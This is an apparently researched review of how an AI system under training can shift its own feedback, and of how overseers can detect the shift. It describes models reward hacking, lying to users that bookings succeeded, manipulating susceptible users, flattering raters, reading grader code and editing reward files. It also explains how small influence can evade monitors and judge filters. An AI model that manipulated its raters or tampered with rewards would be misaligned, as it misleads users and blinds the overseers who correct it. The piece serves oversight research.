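# Detecting gradual manipulation of training feedback by the system being trained

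## How a system in training can shift its own feedback

In reinforcement learning from feedback, people or other AI models score an AI system's outputs, and the developer adjusts the system so that its later outputs score higher. This is the standard method for fitting chatbots and coding assistants to what people want. The method relies on the scores to measure the quality of the work, but the outputs can also affect the scores in ways other than through their quality, because raters look at them all day. If this effect builds up slowly, no single score looks odd, and whoever monitors the feedback has to find a small, lasting change in noisy scores.

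### The training loop

In a hypothetical example, contractors rate a coding assistant's work. The assistant writes two answers to a request for a function that reads dates from a file, and a contractor scores each answer or picks the better one. The contractor is the rater, meaning whoever or whatever gives the feedback. A rater can also be a judge model, which is an AI model that scores another system's outputs. The feedback stream is the sequence of ratings, comparisons or reward scores that the developer uses for training.

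Contractors are slow and expensive, so developers often add a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict the score a rater would give. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe the usual recipe. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same r, raters are equally likely to choose either one. If answer A's r is 1 higher, they choose A about 73% of the time. The developer fits the r values to the choices raters made. Training then raises the assistant's average r, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting version. In many set-ups, the changed assistant writes new answers, contractors rate them, and the cycle repeats.

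*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that could be called "the score": the true quality of an output, which experts with unlimited time might establish, the rating a hurried person gives it, and the cheaper automatic score used in training. Training responds only to the automatic score. The system can act at each step between true quality and that score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists places where it can do so: the feedback that teaches the reward model, the observations the reward model reads, the code that runs it, and the computer memory that holds the result.

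### Four routes

A **standards shift** is a lasting change in how a rater scores everything, including items the system did not produce. Suppose the assistant hands in code without tests for three months, always with a friendly and well-organised note, and the contractors stop expecting tests. One of them now gives a 7 to a human colleague's untested program that she would have given a 5 in the spring. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns to move its user towards "a disposition for assigning high ratings".

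*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case to show how ordinary training can reward a system for shifting its own feedback. The system's actions can change the rater's state of mind, and the rater scores each step according to his state of mind at the time. The training objective is the sum of these scores and has no separate term for the rater's beliefs. In the toy case, a recommender can show conspiracy material to a user named Bob. It loses 100 points the first time, because Bob dislikes the material, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who awards 100 points each time he is shown more. Over any run longer than two steps, converting Bob earns the highest total.

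A change in who the raters are can look the same in the feedback as a change in their standards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between changing what users like and changing who the users are, for instance by driving some away. If the assistant's long answers make strict reviewing tedious and the strict contractors quit, the average mark rises even though no rater's standards have changed.

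In **output-level persuasion**, an output gets a better rating than it deserves while the rater's standards elsewhere stay the same. The assistant's date function fails on leap years, but it comes with a confident paragraph about edge cases and passes the two quick checks the contractor runs, so she gives it a 9. She would still mark her colleague's program as before. Wen and colleagues found in a pilot study that their human reviewers wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they built a training score that checked only the two simplest tests. The model trained on this score learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the reviewers' own tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same weakness in strong judge models, which gave high marks to outputs that misled them.

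A **selection effect** is a bias that arises because the system shapes which outputs raters compare, even though each rating is honest. Suppose an assistant's careful answers happen to use one company's paid software library, while its sloppy answers use a free one. Raters prefer the careful answers because they are better, but their choices also favour the paid library. The reward model learns to favour it too, and training makes the assistant use it more often. Hahm and colleagues attribute the problem to two features of the training loop: comparisons record which answer won but not why, and the system being trained produces the answers being compared. They trained a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". The word became more common even though the labelling model, when comparing answers of similar content, preferred the one without it 79% of the time. An audit of the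 raters would find nothing wrong. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether such a link arises naturally in ordinary training.

**Direct tampering** changes the recorded reward without going through the rater. The assistant, which has access to a company server to run its code, finds the file where a nightly script collects the contractors' marks and changes the 4s to 9s. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares this to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to his salary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing a general-purpose system's reward values is part of the system's environment. Textbook theory rules out direct tampering because it assumes that the reward comes from outside that environment.

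### Blind selection and planned influence

A system can shift its own feedback without wanting anything. Suppose one in fifty of the assistant's answers happen to end with a reassuring line about edge cases, and contractors mark those answers half a point higher. Each round of training makes the line a little more common, until most answers have it. Nobody chose the line, and the assistant doesn't need any representation of contractors or marks for this to happen.

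Training can produce behaviour that looks like deliberate manipulation even when the system hasn't planned it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its conversations with simulated users. New behaviour could arise only from random variation in what the chatbot wrote. Although the chatbot started with safety training, manipulation appeared within a few rounds. When only 2% of the users rewarded manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and behaved normally with the rest.

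Selection also happens outside the training algorithm. Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess on one quantity made another quantity easier to predict later. An ordinary learner did not learn to make the bad guess, because its updates took no account of later steps. When they added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth, the group often did learn to make it. A company that trains several versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the best contractor ratings is also running an outer loop, so examining the training algorithm alone can't settle whether the assistant is rewarded for influencing its feedback.

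Planned influence differs in kind because the system has some model of how its training works and picks outputs for their effect on future scores. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give two conditions for tampering to serve a system's ends: the system must be able to cause the change, and the change must raise the reward it observes. Neither condition mentions understanding, and they remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". But a system that understands its training may find routes that random variation would take very long to discover.

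The ratings will rarely show which kind is at work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three sorts of system that training could favour equally: systems that seek reward or the influence that comes with it, schemers that want influence for some further purpose, and "kludges", patchworks of other motives that happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. The difference matters much less for a detector that works on the ratings, because an extra half point raises them equally whether it came from chance or a plan.

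The system's motive matters when the overseer estimates how bad things could get before an alarm. If blind selection causes the drift, earlier training runs give some idea of how fast and how far scores tend to move. A planning system could take the monitor into account and keep its influence small, perhaps too small for any detector to catch soon enough to help. Past drifts then don't limit future ones, so the overseer has to calculate the worst case over every pattern of influence the system could produce.

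Williams and colleagues used judge models to remove problematic conversations from a chatbot's training data, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. When judge models decide which data a system learns from, training can favour whatever manipulation they miss, even if the system isn't trying to evade them.

### Why a rising score settles nothing

Suppose the contractors' average mark rises from 6.0 to 6.8 over a quarter. The assistant may be writing better code, but the contractors may also have become more lenient, or the code may only look more correct. The average combines changes in quality with changes in marking, so it can't show how much each contributed. A flat average is no more reassuring, since worse code and more lenient marking can cancel out.

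More data of the same kind does not help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this. Suppose the true reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1, and any distortion between the true and observed reward is possible. Then for every possible world there is another in which the true reward is 1 minus the original, but the distortion makes the observed scores identical. The best behaviour in one world is the worst in the other, so any learner's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst strategy available. The theorem is about learners, but an overseer who has only the scores cannot tell the two worlds apart either. Doing so takes outside information, and the paper gets its positive results by assuming that some situations are known to be free of distortion.

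Output-level persuasion can occur without a shift in the judge's standards. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with a fixed judge model supplying the reward. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 57% of the answers to a separate set of test problems at the start and 91% after 150 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Because the judge was fixed, the rise in acceptance came from changes in the model's answers.

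### Two older lines of work

The worry about corrupted reward predates today's language models. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace it to experiments in 1954, in which rats pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain and forgot to eat, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code, including the reward function. When the 2017 theorem and the 2019 test for tampering appeared, researchers were mostly studying idealised agents in toy worlds. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a language model had edited its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, in a deliberately artificial setting. Much of this research is on designs under which a system gains nothing by tampering. Uesato and colleagues, for example, have the supervisor judge an action drawn independently of the one the system actually takes, so that an action that inflates the scores gets no extra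 credit for doing so. Their guarantee covers only tampering that raises all scores in a given situation equally.

Quickest change detection is the study of how soon an observer can notice that something has gone wrong when the time of the change is unknown. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe three parts of the problem: a stream of observations, a change point at which its statistical behaviour changes, and a decision maker who wants to raise an alarm soon after that point without raising many before it. These two goals conflict. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulate a stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, which is far too little to see on a plot. Their detector reacts 60 observations after the change at one alarm threshold, but halving the threshold leads to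 a false alarm at observation 112. The result of a single run depends heavily on chance, and in Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulation of a shift of the same size, a different detector needs about 500 observations.

Change detection began in factories. Walter Shewhart's control chart compared each new measurement with fixed limits and ignored earlier ones, which made it slow to notice small faults. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past measurements, a procedure now called CUSUM. Gary Lorden later showed that when false alarms have to be very rare, CUSUM comes close to the shortest worst-case delay that any method can achieve. Page judged an inspection scheme by the average number of articles sampled before an alarm. That number should be large while the machine works properly, because every alarm then stops production needlessly. Once the machine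 is faulty, the number measures how much scrap piles up before anyone acts. In training feedback, the equivalent of scrap is the distorted ratings that have already been used in training.

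## How large the observed shifts have been

Anyone building a change detector has to decide how small a shift it should catch. Shifts are usually measured in noise units, where one unit is the standard deviation (σ) of a single observation of the monitored quantity. The average of n independent ratings has a standard error of 1/√n noise units. A shift of 0.3 noise units from a known baseline therefore equals two standard errors after about 45 ratings, while a shift of 0.03 needs about 4,400. For yes-or-no ratings, σ is at most 0.5, so a rise of ten percentage points in approval is at least 0.2 noise units.

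Researchers have measured shifts ranging from about two noise units in a single training run to about three hundredths over eight weeks. The largest shift involved no change in the raters.

### Honest ratings, biased model

Hahm and colleagues call it "alignment tampering" when a model in training influences the preference data so that training reinforces a behaviour nobody asked for. To create the selection effect described earlier, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on how to answer prompts containing "can you". About half the time it gave accurate, safe advice that kept mentioning "AI", and the rest of the time it avoided the word and gave poor, even harmful advice.

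The rest of the pipeline was ordinary. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Only the higher-ranked answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the lower-ranked one did in 0.12%.

Hahm and colleagues then optimised against these pairs with three standard methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the language model against a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on the pairs without a separate reward model. In best-of-16 sampling, the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is kept, with no further training of the language model. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under PPO and DPO, and from 0.20 to 0.60 under best-of-16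 sampling.

To test whether the result was specific to GPT-4.1's preferences, the researchers also recruited 20 people online, who each picked the best and worst of four answers for each of 50 prompts. Their choices showed the same pattern. The best answer mentioned "AI" and the worst didn't in 36.05% of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.31%.

Every one of these labels was honest, so having the raters regularly re-score old answers would have revealed nothing. The share of answers containing the word moved by about two noise units. A simple count would have caught that shift almost at once, but the overseer would have to know which word to count. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with nine other biases, including promotion of Nike and Tesla, populist propaganda and talk of self-preservation, and all nine grew.

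The bias did show up in the reward model. Given pairs of answers with similar content, one with the word "AI" and one without, it scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time. The average gap was 0.61 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations of its scores. But this check isn't reliable either. Four reward models trained separately by other groups scored the "AI" version lower in matched pairs, yet best-of-n sampling with them still increased the bias. This happened because the sampling selected from the model's real answers, and the ones that mentioned "AI" were better.

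Hahm and colleagues made the link between quality and bias very strong, so these numbers may not fully carry over to ordinary training. Several of their variations give a better idea of what a weaker link would do. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 sampling raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were equally good, the bias didn't grow. The trigger phrase was unnecessary, since a model with the same link on all prompts went from 45.4% to 97.2%. The researchers also added pairs with a biased winner and an unbiased loser to an ordinary preference dataset, and 5% of such pairs was enough to amplify the bias by an amount comparable to the original.

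Hahm and colleagues used PPO to train two models that had never learned the link, against reward models fitted to the tainted pairs. The bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, or roughly 0.4 and 0.13 noise units. These are perhaps the most useful figures for someone designing a detector. Shifts of this size are much harder to see than a rise to 100%.

### A detector for two kinds of answer, and some failed repairs

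Hahm and colleagues propose a detection method that checks whether the model's answers fall into two groups. For each prompt, they sample 512 answers and record a numerical representation of each from inside a language model. They label the top half by reward as high and the bottom half as low. They use 256 of the answers to find the direction that best separates high from low, then project the other 256 onto it. If the model has two distinct kinds of answer and one kind tends to get higher reward, the distribution of projected points has two humps. They check for more than one hump with the dip test, a standard statistical test.

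Out of 200 prompts, the test flagged 50 for the tampered model and 2 for a comparison model with ordinary fine-tuning. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method can also help find the trigger. It is much worse at picking out individual prompts, since only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the trigger, and the test found 56% of those that did. Hahm and colleagues suggest this is partly because a reward model separates good answers from mediocre ones even without bias, which can split the scores into two groups. The difference between 50 and 2 is still encouraging for deciding whether a model deserves a closer look. But the test is a one-off examination, and a weak or gradual link between quality and bias may not produce two clear groups.

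Most attempts to remove the bias reduced answer quality. One attempt repeated the whole cycle of collecting new pairs from the best model so far, adding them to the old ones, fitting a new reward model and training again from the starting point. The bias grew as before in the second and third rounds and was largely suppressed only in the fifth. By then, both answers mentioned "AI" in 64.52% of the pairs, up from 3.12%, so fewer pairs rewarded the word. The model's answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

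The researchers also tested three reward-model designs intended to resist this sort of exploitation. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. Its bias rate still reached 1.0, while the trained model's win rate against the starting model exceeded 0.90. The other two, InfoRM and RRM, try to remove features unrelated to quality. They held the bias rate to at most 0.59 and 0.67, but their win rates reached only 0.64 and 0.70. Because the good answers were mostly the biased ones, training that avoided the bias also gave up much of the improvement.

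### Wrong answers that look right

The best-known measurement of how much a model's outputs persuade human raters is from 2024 and used models that were small even then. Wen and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

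After the models were trained, raters' approval of their outputs rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. Correctness barely changed. In noise units, these rises in approval are at least 0.12, 0.19 and 0.29 respectively. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and the reward models for the reading task were ordinary. One was trained on public preference data from a website where users compare chatbots.

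In the same experiment, the size of the shift depends on what the overseer measures. Among outputs that were wrong both before and after training, approval on the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. Both increases are nearly half a noise unit. For the first reward model, the increase is up to four times the shift in overall approval, so detecting it could take as little as one-sixteenth as many observations. But the overseer must already know which outputs are wrong, and with the first reward model the raters' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance.

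Wen and colleagues also tried an existing detection method that reads a model's internal activations. It had scored 99.3% at spotting deliberately planted flaws, where guessing would score 50%, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that had emerged from ordinary training. This is a reason for caution about the two-humps test, which has so far succeeded only on models that its inventors had tampered with themselves.

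Later work suggests that automated judges can be easier to move than people. In Wang's experiment with a fixed judge model, acceptance rose by the equivalent of about 0.7 noise units in 150 training steps. Newer evidence on human raters comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than people who heard the case against. Nobody trained a model on those ratings, but if someone had, the ratings would have favoured the misleading conversations.

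### When users supply the reward

Unlike contractors, chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, and the chatbot often has information about them. Williams and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter chatbot on simulated users in four settings: talk about personal problems, booking trips and restaurants, advice on risky decisions, and politics. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell users the booking had gone through, which earned better ratings.

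Most of this is output-level persuasion, but the advice setting comes closer to a standards shift. In that setting, the simulated user was undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication after a transplant. A user who went ahead had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot could raise its later ratings by first changing what the user did. The effect lasted only for that conversation, and the researchers had written the users to react this way.

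For someone watching average ratings, the most worrying result is that the chatbot could single out the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation. Even if all of them switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by only two percentage points, or about 0.04 standard deviations of a single rating if approval is near 50%.

Standard benchmarks often missed the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two benchmarks for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Scores were often about the same as before training, and they did not change for the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, in amounts up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Judge models recognised blatant cases in the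 training conversations but often missed subtler ones. When the researchers used a judge to filter the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators should be harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses common across the whole pool. This protection disappears if annotators chat with the model themselves, since the conversation reveals something about them.

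A real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

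OpenAI gave no figure for the size of the change and didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. It reported that offline evaluations before launch looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy specifically. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the model with the same sort of feedback used to train it. OpenAI launched the model even though a few expert testers said it felt slightly off.

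The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the older version, which took about a day. This output-level persuasion was unprompted and large enough for the public to notice, but it did not show up in the ratings OpenAI had relied on when it decided to launch.

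### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

None of these cases required a model that thinks about its own reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested models for this kind of thinking. In the study, reward-seeking means that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever automated process scores the model's outputs.

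The researchers change what a model believes its grader rewards and its developer wants. They fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each leaning towards what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over its developer.

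Højmark and colleagues tested snapshots from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

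The researchers also planted beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the effect of the grader's preference grew from the earliest of four snapshots to the latest, while the results of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend was strong in some evaluations and mixed in others. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave 15 points and 2.

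This study measured a disposition that makes planned influence more likely. It didn't find a shift in feedback by any of the four routes, since no rater or score changed. Blind selection produced most of the shifts in the other studies, so their sizes are a poor guide to what a model with that disposition would do.

The study also touches on direct tampering, for which there are few numbers. The o3 snapshots searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking. Reading a grading script doesn't change a score, but a system would have to find the script before it could use it to change one. The closest thing to a measured rate of tampering is still Anthropic's 2024 result of roughly one trial in 730.

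### Slow persuasion in people

A lasting change in human raters' standards is the hardest route to measure, and none of the experiments so far measured it. The nearest substitute is a field experiment on political opinion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

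Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the answers had been votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A monitor would have had great difficulty detecting the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had a randomised control group and 2,566 people in the final survey, yet the effect was only about twice its standard error. They couldn't detect any effect in the earlier weekly surveys, each of which had more than 2,300 people. They also saw no clear sign of growth over time, but this is weak evidence against slow accumulation. Each weekly estimate was uncertain by almost 0.02 standard deviations, so a steady rise from zero to 0.034 would have been hard to detect.

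The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to encourage it. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words directly about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

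When opinions did shift, some of the change could last for weeks. In a separate test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that favoured social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

This suggests that occasional, unobtrusive nudges are likely to shift human raters' standards very little, perhaps by a few hundredths of a noise unit over two months. The shift could be larger, though, because a contractor sees the system's work in every item she rates. She may also be less attached to her idea of what deserves a 7 than to her politics, and that idea could change without any argument, just because she has grown used to a certain kind of work. The chatbot in the experiment followed a fixed instruction, whereas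 training on ratings would keep whatever wording worked best. Velez and colleagues note that further training can make models more persuasive than instructions alone do.

Other differences point the opposite way. Raters usually have written guidelines and someone checking their work, while nothing held the participants to their earlier views. The standard deviations also aren't directly comparable. The one in the experiment mostly reflects how much people disagree about basic income, and a single rater scoring similar items probably varies less. The same movement on a five-point scale would then span more standard deviations and be easier to detect. Raters' standards also drift for ordinary reasons unrelated to the system.

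Open conversation may be the better comparison when a system can explain its work at length. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with groups including championship debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, largely because they could supply a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match the AI when it was limited to human speed and length. A coding assistant that attaches a long justification to each program has the same advantage over the contractor who must read it.

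People in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.128 standard deviations, and to call it biased, by 0.120. Both effects were barely statistically significant, but they were more than three times as large as the effect on opinion. Asking raters whether a system seems to be trying to persuade them could therefore reveal influence before their ratings do.

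The table sets these cases side by side, with sizes in noise units (σ) where the published figures allow a conversion.

| Case | Route | Size | Speed | Engineered or unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Selection effect | Biased answers 19% to 100%, about 2σ; no change in rater standards | One training run | Engineered |
| Hahm and colleagues, best-of-16 | Selection effect | Biased answers 20% to 60%, about 1σ | Immediate, once the reward model exists | Engineered |
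| Wen and colleagues | Output-level persuasion of people | Approval up 6.0 to 14.3 points, at least 0.12σ to 0.29σ | One training run | Unprompted |
| Wang | Output-level persuasion of a judge model | Acceptance 57% to 91%, about 0.7σ | 150 training steps | Unprompted |
| Williams and colleagues, 2% of users susceptible | Output-level persuasion | At most 2 points in overall approval, about 0.04σ | A few rounds when all users were susceptible | Behaviour unprompted, users simulated |
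| GPT-4o update, as told by OpenAI | Output-level persuasion | No figure published | One update; clear within three days of rollout | Unprompted |
| Højmark and colleagues | None; a disposition to follow the grader | Gap in promise-breaking 16 to 78 points | One reinforcement learning run | Disposition unprompted, beliefs planted |
| Anthropic's 2024 trials | Direct tampering | 45 of 32,768 trials | Within a single task | Engineered setting |
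| Velez and colleagues, covert | Stand-in for a standards shift | 0.034σ | Eight weeks | Engineered |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Stand-in for a standards shift | 0.36σ | One conversation | Engineered |

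## Choosing measurements the system cannot move

To find out why a score moved, an overseer has to compare it with something the system could not have moved. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat each rating of an AI agent as the sum of the agent's true state, the severity of the particular rater, and noise. When the agent can also affect its own ratings, the sum needs another term:

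score = true quality + rater severity + influence + noise

Rater severity is how far a rater's marks usually fall above or below the marks other people give the same work, and it can drift for ordinary reasons. Influence is the amount the system has added to a score. A standards shift adds to every score the rater gives, output-level persuasion adds to the scores of particular outputs, and direct tampering adds to scores after the rater has finished. A selection effect adds nothing to any score, so a search for inflated scores won't find it.

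The contractors' average mark rose from 6.0 to 6.8 over a quarter. The table below gives three possible explanations and two further measurements. The first measurement is the contractors' average mark on a fixed set of old programs. The second is the average mark experts give the new code after running full tests, assuming the experts' standards have not changed.

| Explanation | Contractors' ratings | Contractors on fixed programs | Experts on new code |
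|---|---|---|---|
| The code is better | 6.0 to 6.8 | 6.0 to 6.0 | 6.0 to 6.8 |
| The contractors are more lenient | 6.0 to 6.8 | 6.0 to 6.8 | 6.0 to 6.0 |
| The code only looks better | 6.0 to 6.8 | 6.0 to 6.0 | 6.0 to 6.0 |

The ratings are identical in all three cases, but the other two columns differ. When several causes act at once, subtraction can separate their effects. If the ratings rise by 0.8, the marks on fixed programs by 0.3 and the experts' marks by 0.2, then better code accounts for 0.2, leniency for 0.3 and persuasion for the remaining 0.3. This assumes that the effects add up and that leniency applies equally to old and new work. Subtraction also adds uncertainty. If each of the three changes has a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the persuasion estimate is about 0.17.

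### Anchor items and rescored outputs

The fixed programs in the example are anchor items, which have trusted labels and are re-scored by raters at intervals. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to monitor judge models. People label the anchors before monitoring starts, and the current judge repeatedly re-scores them. The anchors are not used for anything else in the process. Li tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label, which is usually less noisy than the score because an item's difficulty affects both the score and the label.

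Li's main configuration has 200 anchors and re-scores one for every five ordinary items. That schedule would add a fifth to human raters' workload. With a judge model, a pass through all 200 anchors costs about 31 cents at Li's prices. Getting labels that people trust is the larger expense. If the gap has a standard deviation of one noise unit, 200 re-scorings give a standard error of 0.07, which is enough to detect a shift of about 0.14 noise units but not one of a few hundredths.

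Li points out that changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move the gap. This makes anchors useful for detecting a standards shift, which changes how contractors mark everything, including the anchors. For the same reason, anchors can miss output-level persuasion, which works through something that appears only in the new outputs, such as a confident paragraph about edge cases. A contractor who falls for that paragraph every day can go on marking the anchors exactly as before. In Wang's experiment with a fixed judge, anchors would have shown no change.

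Rescoring old outputs doesn't require trusted labels, because each new score is compared with the rater's own earlier one. The overseer takes outputs that contractors scored in the spring and has the same contractors score them again in the autumn. This shows whether their standards have shifted since the spring, but not whether they had already shifted by then. It also misses persuasion, since an output that fooled a contractor once will probably fool her again. She may also remember the output, which could affect her second score. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once, because people might judge it better the second time.

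The way old outputs are chosen for rescoring can create false drift. Suppose the average mark is 6 and half the variation in marks is noise. Outputs first marked 4 probably had some bad luck, so their second marks will average about 5. If the overseer rescores equal numbers of outputs first marked 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average rises from 5.5 to 5.75 even though nobody has become more lenient. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a study for the American testing organisation ETS, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) compared the usual analysis of rescored exam answers with one that accounts for how the answers were chosen, and found only the second effective. In the example above, weighting each group by how common its first mark was in the whole stream removes the false drift.

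### A second rating of the same output

Blind re-rating can detect persuasion because the second rater examines the new output directly. He doesn't know the first rating, and the overseer shields him from the system's influence as far as possible. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a version at Meta. A human reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the judge model's verdict, and if the two disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and decides. Re-rating costs as much per item as the original rating, or more if the second rater takes longer, so most overseers could afford it only for a sample.

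Clinical trials give some idea of how much blinding matters. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of earlier research, found that trials probably exaggerate the benefit of a treatment when the people assessing the patients know who received it. For subjective outcomes measured on a continuous scale, the exaggeration was 0.2 standard deviations in the one study that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. But while an assessor can examine a patient without knowing which pill the patient took, a rater has to read a program to judge it, and the program itself may be what persuades the rater.

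Hiding the source of an output is therefore not enough, and it didn't protect the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The second rater needs an advantage over the first, such as more time, a full set of tests, or the program without the friendly note.

If the persuasion partly works on the second rater too, the gap between the two ratings shrinks. Suppose the first rater gives an output 0.3 marks more than it deserves and the second gives it 0.18 more. The gap is then only 0.12, and detecting it takes about six times as many re-ratings as detecting the full 0.3.

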